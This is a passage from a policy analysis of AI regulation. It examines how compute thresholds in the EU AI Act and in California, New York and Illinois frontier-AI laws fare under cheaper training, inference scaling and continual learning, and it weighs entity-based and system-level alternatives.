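A method that takes little compute to use could still take a lot to discover. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute drives much of the progress in algorithms, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and may notice things that show up only at large scale. Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes relies on a similar idea.

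Another is serving customers. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that 90% of its machine-learning workload was inference, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that inference uses about four times as much compute as training. If the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would need more than 2,000 data-centre chips running constantly at full speed. If training came to need a thousand times less compute but inference needed as much as before, the developer would still need those 2,000 chips to serve the model at that scale.

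Learning from use would require more computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing it, so a service that also trained once on every token it produced would do about four times as much computation and need more than 9,000 chips. A provider that kept a separate version of the weights for each customer would also lose some of the efficiency of serving many customers with one copy.

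These estimates describe popular products built roughly like today's. A new method might also reduce the compute needed for inference, and a system could learn from a small selection of what it sees. The model that Fan and colleagues let edit its own weights needed only a few hours on one chip. More importantly, someone who wants to do harm doesn't need a billion answers a day. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls can't reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a low-compute model. So if training came to need little compute, the compute used for inference would keep large commercial providers visible but would do little to expose a small group that trained a model for its own use.

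### How far the defence reaches

The defence works best if training becomes cheaper gradually. Regulators already know the large developers, who would probably spend their savings on bigger runs that stayed above the threshold. Regulators would then have time to lower the threshold or test the new abilities before others acquired them. Heim and Koessler expect something like this. They admit that training compute would become less useful if a method other than deep learning, the family of techniques behind language models, took over, but they think the change would be slow. They offer little evidence for that, and in the same passage warn that patterns in past training runs may not last. If a small group suddenly made the breakthrough and published it, the threshold would still catch the large companies, but the first dangerous model might come from someone else.

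Hosted learning leaves the four properties of compute largely intact, since the provider still needs a data centre and regulators can still find it. But the law's method of counting compute fails. Under the AI Act's explanatory text, the total includes computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which appears to leave out everything the system learns later. That omission could be large. If the model in the example started at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then trained on a trillion tokens a day, its total would pass the EU's threshold within a week. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out even the training that follows pre-training, because it usually adds only about 1% and downstream developers repeat it too often to track. It was easier then to assume that learning after the main run would stay small.

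Other researchers have found the same problem in systems without continual learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from working through a problem at length before they answer. It concludes that the Act's definition of training compute covers these models only if regulators stretch its wording quite far, although the Act's provisions for updates help. Proposals for international treaties also use compute thresholds as a first filter, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether compute used for inference should count toward them.

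A wider count would be easy enough to write into law, but it would only identify a provider that regulators already knew about. They would also need to examine how the system had changed. Heim and Koessler recommend testing improved versions of a model periodically and whenever a new model family appears, and a provider could also test regular checkpoints of a learning system. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts thresholds as a first screen but wants governments to add controls on models in use. Fifteen of the twenty such controls in Ansari's survey already have a technical basis in commercial products. That count assumes a cooperative provider, and Ansari rates none of them adequate against a provider backed by a powerful state.

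The defence is weakest for local learning. Copies of a model that learn locally would run on consumer hardware, which Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave out of compute controls, partly to protect people's privacy. No copy would use enough compute to attract attention, and nothing would connect it to a provider. If the original model took enough compute to train, the threshold would still apply to it once, before its developer released the weights. Since nobody can undo a release, Pistillo and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for open-weight models. Sastry and colleagues propose no control that would reach the copies after release. They advise governments and companies to use the powerful hardware they can still oversee to build defences before dangerous abilities spread to hardware they can't.

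## The case for regulating companies and deployed systems instead of models

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds mostly argue about how to identify dangerous models. Other writers think models are the wrong thing to build rules around. Some would regulate the companies that develop models, so that the duties stay in place whatever a company builds next. Others would keep rules for models but add more for the products, agents and cloud services that depend on them. These proposals suit a system that keeps learning on its provider's servers better than a compute threshold does. They are much less useful against a small team with a cheap method.

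### Making the developer the target

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules triggered by some feature of the developer rather than of the model. Dean Ball, who also wrote the Hyperdimensional essay against compute thresholds, worked on the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science and technology office. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could pick another figure, or count only spending on compute.

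Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that companies change more slowly than their products. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the strongest models at maths and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A rule for companies that spend at least $1 billion would presumably have covered OpenAI without anyone having to measure either model.

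They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed and restarted runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Continual learning makes this worse. A law that counted all computation after release would eventually cover most widely used systems, strong or weak, and one that didn't would have to distinguish training from use. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

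A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, but then companies would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could also create a danger by combining a very capable agent that knows nothing secret about pathogens with a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has already shipped mostly can't become riskier because of something its maker does later. American law accordingly regulates banks largely as institutions and drugs one product at a time. An AI service that changes its own weights every day is more like a bank than a drug.

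Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would have a developer tell the public or the government about its riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would impose licences and constant inspections like those nuclear power plants face. A related proposal on Lawfare would have an industry body, supervised by the government, write rules that bind every frontier developer. It describes the idea as under active consideration in the US executive branch.

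For hosted learning, their most useful suggestion is that the company report regularly on whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running, and on which tests it used to look. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to bring a large jump in ability. Nobody would need to decide whether today's system is the same model as last month's, which is the difficulty behind Wilf-Townsend's argument about audits. The reports would still depend on the quality of the tests, though, and a provider with a separate version for each of ten thousand customers could probably examine only a sample.

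### What the state laws actually do

Three American states now have laws that use a company's revenue to determine its obligations. All three define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Judging by their texts, these laws are only a small move towards entity-based regulation.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, adds a revenue test to a compute threshold, according to the unofficial copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Among frontier developers, revenue separates the large ones from the rest.

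Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover public releases, the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of the risks it has found in that internal use. These duties are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Frontier developers with less revenue mainly have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

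New York started closer to a true spending test. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The Act also covered models made by distillation if the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Distillation does not appear in the definitions of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. This left the law less prepared for cheap training, since the clause on distilled models could have covered some that needed little compute.

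Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version, which preceded the final one, are nearly the same as California's. The act's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which starts a year after the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states.

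The advocacy group ARI points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The developer writes its own framework, and its main obligations are to publish and follow it.

Cheap training exposes a further gap. Imagine a company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP last year. This year it discovers a better method and trains a stronger model with 6 × 10²¹, the figure from the cheap-training example. Under California's definition, the company remains a large frontier developer, because it "has trained" a frontier model. But the new model falls more than 16,000 times below the threshold, so legally it isn't a frontier model, and the framework, the release report and the duty to report serious incidents all apply only to frontier models. SB 53 merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other models.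 Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger gives a different result:

| Developer and model | $1 billion spending test | California's revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, high-compute model | Applies | Applies in full |
| Large company, low-compute model | Applies | Applies to the company, but not to this model |
| Start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year and has no sales, high-compute model | Applies | Basic duties only |
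| Small team, low-compute model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

California lawmakers saw part of the problem. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the ones it targeted, or more so. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) adds that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. An earlier draft let the attorney general change the law's scope by regulation. Under the final law only the legislature can do so, and it is likely to act slowly if a method that needs much less compute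 arrives suddenly.

### Adding rules for systems, agents and clouds

The other proposal starts from how much a finished model's abilities depend on what people do with it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for gains in ability that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Google both develops models and rents out cloud computers, so it has a commercial interest in which companies end up with regulatory duties.

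They describe three main kinds. One is inference gain, which comes from using more computation for each answer. A technique called recursive self-aggregation let an open model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who can't access the best model could therefore make up some of the difference by running a weaker one for longer.

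Systems gain is the capability added by the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its cyber operations. Building such a system can be cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is known.

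Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on pathogens or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They acknowledge that the effect of secret data is very hard to estimate and that few actors have any.

They list continual learning among the gains that may matter later and share Wilf-Townsend's worry that a safe system could become unsafe through use. They suggest monitoring after release, but say that much depends on how companies implement the learning.

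Goemans and colleagues conclude that tests before release will miss more and more of what a model can do, because no developer can try every tool, budget and dataset that outsiders might use. They would add four layers of rules. A hypothetical start-up that builds an agent for finding software flaws on top of another company's model shows how the layers divide the work:

- Under system governance, the start-up would test its own product and add safeguards, because the product can do more than the model it uses. Most products don't extend what a model can do in any important way, and finding the few that do would be difficult.
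- Entity governance covers the internal rules, committees and safety staff of the companies involved. The model's developer might require an extra review before it allowed unusually long reasoning, for example.
- Agent governance would limit what the agent could access and give it an identity that other systems could check.
- Cloud governance would have the company that rents out the computers look for signs of misuse. A sudden jump in computation together with an automatic warning about dangerous content might justify inspecting a few records.

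The cloud layer has the most obstacles, including privacy law and the cost of monitoring, and Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has investigated in depth whether it's feasible. They say that model testing and weight security should be "complemented rather than replaced" by all of these layers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also keep a role for rules on models, but a smaller one.

The evidence supports the modest version of the claim. The small open model caught up with a system that was already more than a year old when Goemans and colleagues wrote, much as Hooker described. Goemans and colleagues also concede that many impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still limits what the software around it can achieve. They reply that more people can do serious damage as widely available models improve, even if the strongest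 abilities stay with the strongest models. That is a good reason to add rules for systems, but not to stop testing models.

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan gave up on training compute partly because progress was expected to come increasingly from reinforcement learning that needed much less compute than pre-training. That reason is now weaker, because Goemans and colleagues describe post-training as increasingly resource-intensive, and the state laws already count its compute.

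### Small teams and changing copies

Entity-based regulation depends on money much as compute thresholds depend on compute. Both rely on frontier work needing scarce resources that regulators can track, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains. If a new method removed that need, a team that spent $5 million on a dangerous system would fall below any spending or revenue threshold meant for large companies. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would then regulate thousands of harmless start-ups, and regulators could no longer focus their scarce expertise on a few firms, which is the main advantage of a high threshold.

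Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still create risks and need rules. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous ability, lawmakers could write separate rules for them, though Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They say they have no very good answer to the wider problem, and they recommend heavy spending on making infrastructure harder to attack.

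For the small team, this comes closer to conceding the point than answering it. A test based on company size would find the developer in time only if Greenblatt is right that the first powerful version of a new method will need a large cluster.

A company might also try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among several smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is easier to handle, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and only a few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. The state laws already combine the revenue of affiliates.

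Learning after release raises a different objection. If the important changes happen in users' hands, as Wilf-Townsend expects, a rule for developers is less effective. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. A company that retrains an open model on its customers' work probably isn't one either, because California and New York both define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself used or intends to use, and retraining needs little.

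The objection is weaker when the provider hosts the system, because the regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover each version the company runs as the system changes. If a business retrains someone else's model and sells the result, Goemans and colleagues' system layer would give that business its own duties, something current state laws mostly don't do.

Copies that learn on users' own hardware are much harder to regulate. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that entity governance works poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development, and cloud monitoring can't detect a copy that never runs in a cloud. Agent identities could help a little if banks and websites refused to deal with agents that lacked them. The developer's decision to release the weights is the last point at which a rule for companies clearly applies, so the rule could require the developer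 to consider what the copies might later learn. The developer would have to judge this before any of the learning had happened.

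## Does training compute still show which systems are dangerous?

The American state laws sort developers by revenue only once they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, also start at a FLOP threshold. Both systems treat training compute as a fair sign of what a model can do. It has become a weaker sign over the past few years, and a new way of building AI could weaken it much further.

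### The thresholds now in law

| Rule | Training compute | Effect of passing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones, so its provider must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, if the model also generates language, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright | In use, but not binding |
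| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | The company becomes a frontier developer | California's law in force, the other two from 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked |

Lawmakers chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

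The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law from the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must do so when technical developments make it necessary. It doesn't appear to have done so by the beginning of December 2026. Reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made no commitment, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

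The European Commission based the lower EU figure, 10²³ FLOP, on a small set of example models. Its consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, as the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the figure tenfold a few months later. The Commission had decided that its examples below 10²³ came from universities and non-profit groups and were not typical of the models the Act is meant for. It kept eight widely used models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion weights, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The figure therefore reflects how companies were training small models in 2025, and a new method would make it out of date.

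The only federal compute threshold in the US, 10²⁶ FLOP, was set by an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It may never have applied to a finished model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, checked the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, at the end of 2024. They found around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and none known to be above 10²⁶.

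### What goes into the total

Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count computation differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including pre-training, later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of examples) and the generation of private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the developer should count the computation used to write all 100.

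When providers report a model's training compute, they leave out the computation spent on tests, on experiments done only for research, and on generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They also leave out the training of any stronger model whose answers were used to train the new one. So a company that spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10²⁴ on a small one distilled from it reports roughly 2 × 10²⁴ for the small one, plus the computation used to generate the large model's answers.

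The estimate can come from the size of the model and its data, with the formula from the first section, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second × share of full speed achieved

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at half speed for 23 days, reach about 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers are allowed an error of up to 30% when they estimate a model's training compute. They should make the estimate before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

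The state laws also count fine-tuning. The executive order was unclear about whether it counted, which is one of the loopholes Pistillo and Villalobos set out to close.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, something that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. A tenfold fall then takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years. Estimates of *r* differ enormously, and so do the results:

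| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²³ | What 10²⁵ becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The lower rates are better supported. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites research that puts the fall at two- to sixfold a year. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) relies on an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so better methods alone would account for somewhat less.

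The highest estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall are hard to believe over long periods. The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023. If the compute needed to match a model trained with that much had since fallen by a factor of 60 a year, one data-centre chip could now train an equivalent in 13 hours. At a factor of 16 a year, it would take the chip four weeks. Nobody appears to have trained a model as good as the best of 2023 from scratch with anything like so little compute. Rates this high probably apply to short periods, or to small models trained on the answers of larger ones.

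Even slow gains in training efficiency matter to a regulator. Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 and found that it could help an amateur design a biological weapon. If the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell threefold each year, somebody could train one below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2029, or by the spring of 2028 if it fell sixfold each year. A regulator relying only on the threshold would need to lower it before then.

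A one-off thousandfold gain, the size assumed in the cheap-training case, would allow no such planning. It would cut the compute needed for the 10²⁶ model to 10²³, the point at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A model that had needed 10²⁵ would need only 10²², a tenth of that threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model below 10²³ would still count as general-purpose if it turned out to be widely capable, but somebody would have to notice that it was.

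Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. A regulator should therefore raise the threshold to single out the most advanced models, but lower it to catch a particular ability. If frontier runs grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold, the two ideal thresholds end up more than 1,700 times apart after three years, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

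One answer is to give up on the second purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Alexander Erben and others for the Commission's research service, recommends using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. (Heim is also an author, but this is not his paper with Koessler of the same name.) By that standard 10²⁵ was about right at the end of 2024, when around 20 models exceeded it. It is too low now if tens more have passed it, and it would be far too low in 2028 if 165 models exceed it, as one projection in an earlier section suggests. If the number of models near the frontier stayed roughly constant while their compute grew four to five times a year, the threshold would have to reach about 2 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 to keep the list at 20.

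### Strong models that used less compute

A compute threshold meant to cover the most advanced models works only if those models also used the most training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, though OpenAI published neither total. If so, ranking models by compute would place GPT-5 below an older and generally weaker model. This is less of a problem for a fixed threshold, because a model can use less compute than its predecessor and still be well above 10²⁵ operations.

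DeepSeek-R1 is the harder case for compute thresholds. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for its own reasoning model, o1. That amount of compute is about a third of the EU's threshold and 3.5% of the American one. R1 came out some months after o1, so a regulator watching the leading companies could still have seen this level of performance at OpenAI first. But the delay was short, and DeepSeek published the model's weights.

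Erben and colleagues say that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, partly because reasoning models gain so much from the computation they do while answering. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

### Computation spent on the answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this could "break" the strategy of governing AI through training compute. His argument starts from evidence that developers can trade one kind of computation for the other. A tenfold increase in inference on a task often helps about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

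effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal computation to answer a question has 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 effective orders of magnitude of training compute. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its actual training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

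The extra computation needn't cost much. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-weight model of earlier examples takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes about half an hour on one data-centre chip. A company couldn't afford that for every customer, but a small group could afford it for a few important questions.

According to Ord, many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation brings no improvement, and getting past it takes a good deal of research. He doubted that anyone could make use of 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a model like GPT-4. But the plateaus have been moving. OpenAI showed o3, a later reasoning model, making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

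Extra inference helps some tasks much more than others. It helps most when a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding, and when the work takes people a long time. Finding flaws in software fits both descriptions. Much of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon doesn't fit the first, because a computer can't check whether a laboratory procedure works. If this is right, training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger sooner in cybersecurity than in biology.

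Companies can also use the extra inference inside training. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, a search program ran the neural network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which improved the next round of searches. A language model could learn in a similar way from its own long chains of reasoning.

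The EU's method of counting handles this case quite well because it includes the computation used to generate private training data. If a company improved a model with such data, the model's count would probably rise along with its ability. Ord expects some mixture of the two uses, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions.

### Drafting repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques a developer could use to stay below a compute threshold, and suggest how a regulator should adjust for each.

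Fine-tuning is the least troublesome. They found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They suggested that American regulators count it when it exceeds 15%. The EU and the three states already count any amount, so that gap has largely closed.

Another technique is to train a new model with the help of an old one, as in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and want regulators to take the saving into account. Under such a rule, a distilled model that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the EU's stricter duties. In its guidelines a few months later, the Commission instead let providers leave out the compute used to train the older model.

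A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding weights and then continue the training, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. If a company did this with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, the model would be equivalent to one trained in the ordinary way with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the saving was 20%, or 2 × 10²⁵ if it was 76%. This range is too wide to show which side of the EU's threshold the model belongs on.

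They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times that amount reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These estimates agree fairly well with Ord's rule of thumb.

Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their numbers come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. A more basic problem is that adjusting for the savings would make compute less attractive to regulators, who value it because a developer can calculate it before training and an outsider can check it. A total with a factor of ten for one technique and somewhere between 1.25 and 4 for another is much easier to dispute, and engineers would have to estimate the factors again with each new method.

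### The repairs under cheap training

The three most commonly proposed fixes are for regulators to count inference compute along with training compute, set the threshold relative to the frontier, or add tests of ability as a second way for a model to fall under the rules.

| Repair | Cheap training | Hosted learning | Local learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count inference | Too small a correction | Mostly measures how popular the service is | Nobody can count it |
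| Threshold relative to the frontier | Covers large companies, misses a small team | Covers the provider, but doesn't register later changes | Applies once, to the original model |
| Tests of ability as a second trigger | Work if regulators know that the model exists | Work if someone repeats them | Cover only the released version |

In the case where training needs little compute, a model as capable as today's frontier takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Even with 10,000 times the normal inference, Ord's formula raises that figure to only about 4 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU's threshold. The formula describes current methods, and the new method would make each operation a thousand times more effective. A regulator would have to know about that gain to correct for it.

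Ord points out a further problem with counting inference. Compute thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but users decide how much inference a model uses, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. He suggests covering every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus those above perhaps 10²⁴ that have been trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. The rule would have covered DeepSeek-R1, but not the model in the cheap-training case.

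Caparelli Piochi would keep the threshold unchanged and have providers declare the longest reasoning they allow, then test for dangerous abilities at that setting. This is a sensible addition for models that run on a company's servers. For open-weight models, the declared limit would only be a statement in the documentation, since anyone who downloads the weights can allow longer reasoning.

A threshold set relative to the frontier can rise with the largest training runs, as Erben and colleagues in effect recommend, or fall as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. California came close to the second approach. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which was later vetoed, covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. If a discovery had cut the compute needed a thousandfold, the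 threshold would have dropped to 10²³ FLOP without any action from the legislature. It is the only threshold discussed here that adjusts automatically when training needs less compute.

Lawmakers replaced the draft rule with a fixed number, and the draft did have faults. A developer would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, which is hardest when the method is new. The compute threshold would also have kept falling with ordinary progress, to about 10²⁵ by late 2026 if the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, and would eventually have covered many models that nobody considers dangerous any more. Hooker's proposal to rank models by several measures of risk avoids this second fault, but ranking them requires knowing which models exist.

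Tests of ability also need a trigger. The EU already has one in the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, and its decision need not depend on compute. The details are unfinished, however. According to LexisNexis, the Commission listed further work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority for 2026, though it was uncertain whether they could still be adopted that year.

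Another criterion is how many people a model reaches. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same series of studies for the Commission, proposes a way to measure this, because faults such as bias do more harm in a widely used model. A popular model would then be covered even if it took little compute to train. If a small team kept its model private, there would be no reach to measure, no large data centre and no published test results, so none of these repairs would detect it.

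### Whether learning after release counts

How the compute threshold applies to hosted learning depends largely on whether the law treats learning in use as training. The AI Act's explanatory text appears to leave it out, but the Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model for as long as it exists, even if its provider develops it further after release. A provider whose estimate is below 10²⁵ must keep monitoring compute throughout that time, and any computation that directly changes the weights should count toward the total.

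On that reading, hosted learning counts, so the gap described earlier is narrower than the Act's text suggests. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so they probably cover a provider that runs a loop like Cursor's. No court appears to have considered whether they also cover a system that updates itself without an engineer deciding to train it.

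Counting the learning also causes a problem, because a cumulative total never falls. A model that starts at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and learns from 10 billion tokens a day, a hundredth of the volume assumed earlier, would add 6 × 10²¹ FLOP a day and pass 10²⁵ after about 22 months. The total would be the same whether the model had become much more capable by then or had spent the time learning new product names and forgetting old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a rule would eventually cover most widely used systems, and they are right about any provider that trains on a good part of its traffic.

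The result also depends on what counts as one model. If the provider keeps a separate version for each of 10,000 customers, and each version learns from 100 million tokens a day, the versions together learn from a trillion tokens a day. They would pass the threshold within a week if added together, while each version alone would take more than 180 years. The Commission's broad definition of a model seems to favour adding them together. But the guidelines don't cover a model that divides into thousands of versions that never merge again, and a provider would have an obvious reason to count them separately.

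Some changes would hardly register under either. A system that writes notes to itself and reads them back changes no weights, so it probably adds nothing to its training compute total, however much its work improves. Fan and colleagues let a model edit its own weights, and it improved, but the few hours on one chip used only around 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. If later systems learn this efficiently, their training compute will stay almost constant while their behaviour changes.

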